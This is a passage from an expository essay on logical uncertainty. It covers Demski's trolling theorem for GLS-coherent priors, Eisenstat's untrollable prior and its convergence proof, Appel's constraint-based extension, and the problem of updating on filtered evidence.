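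A GLS-coherent prior P and a theorem prover together make a program of this kind. Its nth revision is P conditional on the provability of the first n theorems the prover finds. If the prover finds the theorems in the troll's order, L(x, n) has no limit for some x, so the second condition fails. A uniformly coherent method of this type would therefore need a guarantee about the prover as well as a good prior. Demski considered this a bad sign because earlier results on logical uncertainty had not needed to assume much about the order of the theorems.

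The result leaves open whether P converges for well-chosen orders, perhaps even for a large class of them. But if convergence is impossible or very fragile, uniform coherence is too.

### The agent's own theorem prover

An agent could protect itself from an outside troll by ignoring it, but it cannot ignore its own theorem prover, which also has to find theorems in some order. Demski describes this as his real concern in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, where the troll only stands for the agent's own prover finding theorems in a bad order.

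A theorem prover could mislead the agent without being designed to, because doing so takes less skill than the proof of the theorem suggests. The factor P(□(x → y) | ◊x) is never above 1, so no theorem of the form x → y raises P(◊x), and each one lowers it unless the agent was already sure that PA would prove the implication if it did not refute x. The factors also do not need to be near 1/2, because, as Demski's follow-up points out, their product only has to approach zero. For example, the factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1, but the product of the first n is 1/(n + 1).

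The same factors arise even when nobody selects the theorems. Under the coin-flip prior, suppose the prover finds that x₁ implies x₂, that x₂ implies x₃, and so on. In a chain of n sentences, once one is true all the later ones are too, so only n + 1 combinations of truth values remain, all equally likely. The first sentence is true in one of them and the last in n of them. With a chain of a hundred sentences, the agent gives x₁ a probability of 1/101 and x₁₀₀ a probability of 100/101. This is sensible if x₁ is an arbitrary claim strong enough to imply ninety-nine others. But if x₁ is a theorem and the prover happened to find the links before the proof of x₁, the agent has lowered its probability for a true sentence from 1/2 to 1/101.

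The prover's approach to a conjecture x can have the same effect. Assuming x and seeing what follows produces theorems of the form x → y, while attempting a proof by contradiction produces theorems of the form ¬x → y. The first method pushes the agent towards thinking that PA refutes x and the second towards thinking that PA proves it, even if neither has produced a contradiction. The agent's opinion of x then depends partly on which assumption it has spent more time on.

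If the agent proves y before it sees x → y, the implication is harmless because it gives the agent nothing to update on. An agent is therefore safe from the troll if it reaches every theorem before the troll does, without changing its own search to suit the troll. But being faster than the troll does not help an agent whose own prover reaches x → y before y.

A commenter under *All Mathematicians are Trollable* suggests a more balanced search, in which the prover always follows "x implies y" with "not x implies y". The two theorems would push the probability of x in opposite directions, so it might stay within a tolerable range. This rule alone is too weak, because the prover can use the sentence x → y in place of y. Then "x implies (x → y)" is equivalent to x → y, while "not x implies (x → y)" is a tautology that the agent already knows, so the prover obeys the rule but only the downward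 push has any effect.

Beliefs can swing endlessly without a malicious source in ordinary statistics too. In a coin-tossing example like the one in *Radical Probabilism*, an agent considers it equally likely that a coin lands heads 1/3 of the time or 2/3 of the time. The coin is actually fair. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails keeps returning to zero, and each time it does, the agent returns to even odds. The next toss then raises its probability for one of the hypotheses to 2/3, so its beliefs never settle. Neither this agent nor a computable prior over the sentences of PA has a correct hypothesis to settle on. In a general version that Demski warns has many caveats, no computable prior guarantees convergence if the agent's observations can include logical combinations of other observations, such as the implication x → y.

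Demski called the trolling result concerning but "not yet totally damning". At the time, he saw a conflict between two of his goals. By his planning argument, an agent that updated on proofs in a non-Bayesian way would want to modify itself to use Bayes' rule, which would make it easier to troll. If the change also raised its expected utility, it was unclear why the agent should care about trolls. The conflict no longer held once he dropped the link between endorsement and conditioning in *Questioning GLS-coherence*. There he cited the trolling theorem as evidence that building a good response to proofs into a Bayesian update is at best severely difficult.

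The trolling post also asks whether an agent could avoid misleading itself by following some principle in choosing what to prove next. Demski had none to offer, and in the follow-up he wrote that nobody yet knew whether convergence was possible under any order of proofs at all.

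## Attempts to avoid the trolling result

The trolling theorem applies to agents that condition on each theorem without considering who chose it. Demski reports that someone at MIRI identified this as the problem. If you watch someone take balls out of a ball pit, what you conclude about the colours in the pit should depend on how they choose the balls. Likewise, an agent that expects to be shown only evidence against x should hardly change its belief in x when that evidence arrives. In 2016 Demski had no good way to model this.

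### Predicting the order of the proofs

In the trolling theorem, conditioning on □(x → y) multiplies the odds of ◊x by P(□(x → y) | ◊x). If the agent already expects the implication to be provable, this factor is close to 1 and the update barely changes the odds. If the agent learns the troll's habits so quickly that successive factors are 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, their product stays above 0.57, so the troll can never halve the original odds.

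Demski's follow-up to the trolling theorem shows that no computable GLS-coherent prior can learn this fast. Take any x with 0 < P(◊x) < 1, and let y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on be all the theorems of PA, in whatever order a theorem prover finds them. The troll announces □(x → y₁), then □(x → y₂), and so on through the whole list. Since each factor is conditional on the earlier announcements, the product of the first n is

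P(□(x → y₁) ∧ … ∧ □(x → yₙ) | ◊x).

As n grows, this falls towards a limit L, which is the probability, given ◊x, that PA proves every implication on the list. If L were positive, the odds of ◊x would converge to L times their original value. If L is zero, P(◊x) goes to zero, so P(x) does too.

To see that L is zero, suppose it is positive. A GLS-coherent prior is a distribution over worlds, or complete lists of truth values, so we can draw a world at random. With positive probability, ◊x is true in that world and so is □(x → z) for every theorem z. In such a world, if z is refutable, ¬z is a theorem, so □(x → ¬z) is true. If □(x → z) were true as well, □¬x would be too, contradicting ◊x. So □(x → z) is false for every refutable z. The truth values of □(x → z) in a random world therefore separate theorems from refutable sentences with positive probability.

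(Demski's own last step is slightly different. He notes that x also has a positive chance of being true, and that x together with all the implications yields every theorem. But two events can each have a positive chance without having a positive chance of occurring together. Sorting by □(x → z) avoids this problem because x need not be true.)

No program can separate theorems from refutable sentences, but the argument also needs a randomly drawn world to have zero probability of separating them. This follows from the computability of P. If a randomly drawn world is a separating world, the probability that it is one tends to 1 as we learn more of its truth values. So if separating worlds have positive probability, conditioning P on some finite set of truth values raises their probability above 2/3. □(x → z) then has conditional probability above 2/3 for every theorem z and below 1/3 for every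 refutable z, so a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing this probability to within a small error. Since no program can separate them, L is zero.

Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare had proved a more general result in 1972. A completion of PA is a consistent set of sentences that contains all of PA's theorems and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. As Bienvenu and Porter restate the result in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014), no program with access to random bits has a positive chance of producing a completion, even if the program is allowed to get stuck on some runs. They also present a stronger result, which they trace to earlier work by Levin and Stephan: the chance that such a program gets the first n entries of a completion right goes to zero at a computable rate as n grows.

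So for each x, the same list of implications works against every computable, weakly non-dogmatic GLS-coherent prior that starts out uncertain about ◊x. The troll does not need to search for effective theorems or know anything about the prior. The list works even when x is a theorem, as long as nobody shows the agent a proof of x. To push the probability back up, the troll switches to implications from ¬x, but it then has to track the agent's probabilities to know when to switch.

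Demski had hoped for a prior that could be trolled only by someone with more computing power than the agent. This result makes that look very unlikely, because listing theorems can take very little computing power. Giving the agent an excellent pattern predictor does not help either. Demski concludes that the designer would have to make the prior uncomputable, give up its coherence, or weaken the predictor until it no longer becomes certain of regular patterns.

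The agent conditions on □(x → y) being true, not on the troll printing it. It could run the troll's program and know exactly what the troll will print next, but to expect every item on the list to be true, it would already have to believe them all.

### Naming the proof

Miëtek Bak suggested the logic of explicit proofs to Demski. It replaces □x with p:x ("p is a proof of x") and might also help against trolls.

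Reflection is much less delicate in such a logic. For any particular p, PA itself proves p:x → x. If p codes a proof of x, then PA proves x and hence the implication. If it does not, PA can verify that p:x is false, which also gives the implication. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns the statement that some proof of x exists.

The agent still cannot know all these facts in advance. Checking whether p is a proof of x is a finite calculation, but an agent whose prior included the results of all such checks would give every theorem probability 1, which no computable coherent prior can do. So the agent has to remain uncertain about the results of some calculations it could easily carry out.

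Would it be harder to troll? The GLS version of the trick relies on the fact that □¬x implies □(x → y), so the announcement removes none of the probability of □¬x. Explicit proofs have no such guarantee. A proof of ¬x can be turned into a proof of x → y, but there is no reason why this should be the particular proof p that the troll has shown. The odds of x are multiplied by

P(p:(x → y) | x) / P(p:(x → y) | ¬x),

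and the logic says little about how large this ratio is. A well-designed prior might keep the product of these ratios away from zero, but a bad one might not, so changing the logic only leaves room for a solution. The prior that did solve the problem also makes the agent condition on something more specific than "x is provable", but it uses the position of x in a sequence of announcements instead of a proof.

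### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat's prior, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, draws a sequence of sentences from a distribution μ as Demski's does, but tests only for contradictions in propositional logic. Eisenstat added the interpretation that the sequence is the order in which nature, or a theorem prover, announces truths to the agent. When the agent sees a proof of s, it conditions on "the next announcement is s".

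This is stronger information than s itself. In the earlier example with a, ¬a, b and ¬b in the draw, conditioning on the truth of "a or b" gave a probability of 2/3, while making "a or b" an axiom and starting again gave 5/8. If we add "a or b" to the draw with a tiny weight and condition on its being the first announcement, we get 5/8. In general, the rest of the sequence depends only on μ and what is already on the list, so conditioning on the first n announcements is the same as rebuilding the prior with those n sentences as axioms. This reconciles the two kinds of update, which Demski and Garrabrant had been unable to do.

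It is also easy to see why the troll's power is limited. Call x undecided if neither x nor ¬x follows by propositional logic from the announcements so far. The next sentence drawn from μ could then be x, and nothing would reject it. Rejecting other sentences only makes this more likely. So P(x) is at least μ(x). In the same way P(¬x) is at least μ(¬x), and therefore

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(¬x)

for as long as x is undecided, whatever the agent has seen.

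To compare the two kinds of conditioning, suppose a sentence is drawn at random, with probability very close to 1/22 for each of x, ten unrelated sentences y₁ to y₁₀, and the negations of all eleven. The implications x → yᵢ share the tiny remaining probability. The troll shows the agent some of these implications.

| Implications shown | P(x) if the agent conditions on their truth | P(x) if it conditions on their announcement |
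|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 15/64 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | about 1/11 |

In the second row, the next draw that matters is equally likely to be x, ¬x, y₁ or ¬y₁. Drawing x makes x true, drawing ¬x or ¬y₁ makes it false, and drawing y₁ returns its probability to 1/2, so the average is 3/8. An implication still lowers the probability of x, as it should, but in the right-hand column the probability can never go below μ(x), which is about 1/22.

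None of this contradicts Garrabrant's version of the trolling theorem. Eisenstat's prior is computable and coherent with propositional logic, and an agent that used it but conditioned on theorems themselves would be just as easy to troll as before.

### Why the probabilities converge

The bounds alone would allow P(x) to swing between them forever. *An Untrollable Mathematician* also proves that P(x) converges, and a commenter there gives a simpler version of one step in the proof.

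Suppose the announcements never decide x, and choose a small number ε. There is a finite set F of sentences, including x, such that the sentences outside F have total weight less than μ(x) × ε/2. Now continue the random draw from any point. While x is undecided, each draw is far more likely to be x than something outside F. The chance that the process settles x before it draws anything outside F is more than

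1 / (1 + ε/2),

which is greater than 1 − ε/2.

F is finite, so its sentences have only finitely many truth assignments. Announcements can only rule out more assignments, so eventually they stop ruling out any. From then on, new announcements can affect P(x) only through runs that leave F before settling x. These runs have probability less than ε/2, so P(x) changes by less than ε. Since ε was arbitrary, P(x) converges.

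The order of the announcements does not affect the limit, because the assignments that are eventually ruled out depend only on which sentences are announced. This resolves Demski's main worry, that the agent's own theorem prover might find theorems in a bad order. If the prover eventually finds every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with PA.

As with any approximation to a distribution coherent with PA, no program can determine in general how close the current value is to the limit. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless in practice for that reason. I think this matters less here than it might seem, because the agent acts on its current probabilities, which a program can compute to any desired accuracy.

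### Reflection without provability

Eisenstat's agent is certain that if s is announced, then s is true, because every announcement is one of the sentences that make up the sampled world. This certainty plays the same role as the reflection axiom □s → s, but the construction does not involve provability.

Eisenstat's approach also fits the planning argument somewhat better. An agent with a GLS-coherent prior had to infer □x from having a proof of x, and GLS did not cover that step. Eisenstat's agent conditions on the announcement it has received. But its designer still has to connect the theorem prover to the announcements, and a printout from someone else's machine counts as an announcement only if the designer connects that machine too.

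GLS-coherence is compatible with this approach. We can replace the test for propositional contradictions with a test for contradictions in GLS and let the announcements include sentences like □t. The proofs of the bounds and of convergence require only that a program can carry out the test and that any list that passes still passes after we add at least one of x and ¬x. Both conditions hold for GLS. So a prior can be GLS-coherent, computable and safe from trolling in Demski's sense, provided the agent conditions on "the next announcement is □t" instead of on □t.

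### How little the bounds protect

Because the weights in μ add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have μ(x) ≥ 0.01. For all the others, the lower bound on P(x) is below 1%. In the earlier betting example, the troll bought a ticket worth $1,000 for $1. The lower bound rules this out only if μ(x) is above 0.001, which can be true of fewer than 1,000 sentences. If μ halves the weight of a sentence for each extra symbol, making a sentence 30 symbols longer lowers its bound by a factor of about a billion.

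Whether a sentence gets useful protection therefore depends largely on its length. An induction argument may cover infinitely many cases that seem essentially alike, but only finitely many can have a lower bound above any given level. Convergence applies to every sentence, so the troll can't cause large swings forever, but a single large swing at the wrong time may still cost the agent money.

The agent also, strangely, expects to be told eventually whether each sentence is true, even if PA leaves the sentence undecided. If μ(x) and μ(¬x) are both 0.01, the agent gives at most a 1 in 24,000 chance that x remains undecided through 500 announcements. If that happens anyway, the agent learns nothing from it and still gives at least a 2% chance that x or ¬x comes next. If all the announcements are theorems of PA, this can continue forever.

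For the same reason, the agent never notices that someone is selecting the evidence. Even after a troll has announced a thousand consequences of x in a row, the agent expects the next announcement to come from the same distribution μ as before, apart from sentences that are now ruled out. This expectation keeps the lower bound in place, so the agent's inability to learn about the troll is part of what protects it.

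It is equally poor at finding patterns in mathematics. If φ(1) to φ(1000) have all been announced but have no stated connection to φ(1001), they do essentially nothing to raise the probability it assigns to φ(1001). A logical inductor would learn such a pattern. Demski still regarded logical induction as the gold standard, but hoped that simple sampling processes might acquire more of its good properties.

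Finally, the bounds only limit a troll that tells the truth, because the agent assumes that the announcer is honest. If someone announces "1 + 1 = 3" before the agent has learned otherwise, the agent becomes permanently certain that 1 + 1 = 3. It could not condition on a later announcement of the negation, because that announcement would have probability zero.

### Appel's extension

Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tries to make Eisenstat's prior capable of learning. The approach is modeled on the older variant of Demski's prior that draws whole programs. After verifying many of a program's outputs, that variant can raise the probability it assigns to the rest.

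Eisenstat's prior is computable because we can calculate in advance how many draws will almost certainly settle x. We would lose this property if we simply drew programs. Whatever deadline we set, some programs print x only after it, and their total probability may be too large to ignore.

Appel's solution is to draw constraints instead. A constraint is a program that looks at a finite list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a fixed time limit. Propositional consistency can be one constraint. Trust in a machine can be another, which rejects any list that contains both "the machine outputs s" and ¬s. The process keeps a pool of constraints and repeats these steps:

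1. Draw a new constraint, and add it to the pool if it runs within its time limit and accepts the list so far.
2. Draw a sentence s, and ask every constraint in the pool whether it would accept s and whether it would accept ¬s as the next entry.
3. Throw out every constraint that runs out of time or rejects both.
4. Compare the total weight of the constraints that accept only s with the total weight of those that accept only ¬s. Add s or ¬s to the list at random, with chances in proportion to these weights, and throw out the losing side.

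When the agent conditions on theorems, it rules out constraints that contradict them and keeps those that mathematics obeys. Appel argues that the agent should therefore come to rely on the true constraints. It could trust a machine's answers one at a time without ever giving positive probability to the machine's whole infinite output. The attempt to predict the troll failed because it required that probability to be positive.

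Another attraction is that the agent need not enforce all of propositional logic from the start. Like any real reasoner, and unlike Eisenstat's agent, it could then be uncertain about a very complicated formula built with "and", "or" and "not".

The post acknowledges that much of this is unproved and that it only hand-waves at the prior's good properties. An update describes a gap. A constraint that catches only some contradictions may accept a list that can later be extended with neither s nor ¬s, and step 3 then throws the list out. The agent can foresee this, so it becomes almost certain that the constraint will stop holding one day, even if it has held without exception so far. Appel proposes letting the process stop when it reaches such a list and rescaling the probabilities of s and ¬s so that they add up to 1. The post claims that a program could still compute the result, but leaves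 the proof for later.

Combining the prior with ordinary prediction is also difficult. The prior must be nearly certain to settle s within a known number of steps, but a good predictor may have learned that neither s nor ¬s will be announced for an astronomically long time.

### Filtered evidence

Demski returned to trolling in March 2020 in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, which presents it as part of a general difficulty Bayesians have with filtered evidence. Filtered evidence is evidence that somebody has selected before passing it on. When Carol says X, the usual advice is to condition on the fact that she said it, not just on X. To do that well, the listener needs a model of how Carol decides what to say.

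The difficulty comes from combining three assumptions about the listener:

- Its probabilities are computable and coherent with propositional logic.
- It is certain that whatever Carol says is true.
- It gives positive probability to every program that Carol might be following.

One such program lists all the theorems of PA. Let H be the hypothesis that Carol is following it. The listener can run the program to find out what Carol will say at any step if H is true, so suppose the listener's probabilities given H reflect this. Since the listener trusts her, it must be certain, given H, that what she says is true. Every theorem comes up at some step, so P(x | H) is 1 for every theorem x and 0 for every refutable sentence. A program that computed these probabilities would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. Slight distrust makes no difference, since the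 probabilities of a listener who was only 90% sure of each statement given H would still separate them.

Demski emphasised that the problem is not the lack of a good model of Carol. The assumptions, taken individually, allow the listener's hypotheses to include a perfect model of her. He accepted a commenter's summary that a listener can't update perfectly on "Carol said X", because understanding why she said it might require, in the worst case, knowing everything she will ever say.

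Eisenstat's prior avoids the contradiction by giving up the third assumption, since it includes only announcers that draw sentences at random from μ. An agent could instead give H positive probability but remain unsure what the program prints until running it. The agent would then need a way to learn from the results, which is the original problem of updating on calculations.

Demski's post did not give a practical case in which this kind of failure matters. A reply, *the impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, proposed political journalism as one. One commenter objected that readers can often check the text of a law, a court ruling or a scientific paper, and that the facts tend to become clearer with time. Another thought the claim needed a precise mathematical statement and a proof.

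Researchers in inductive logic are still looking for a computable probability function that learns logic in a reasonable way. In June 2026 Mercier and colleagues named this as a direction for further research, and their bibliography lists none of Demski's or Eisenstat's work. They suggest using impossible worlds and requiring only that an agent that has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B. Any prior coherent with propositional logic meets this requirement when conditioned on both, including priors whose probabilities a troll can push almost anywhere. So their requirement would need an additional condition on how beliefs behave over a long series of updates.
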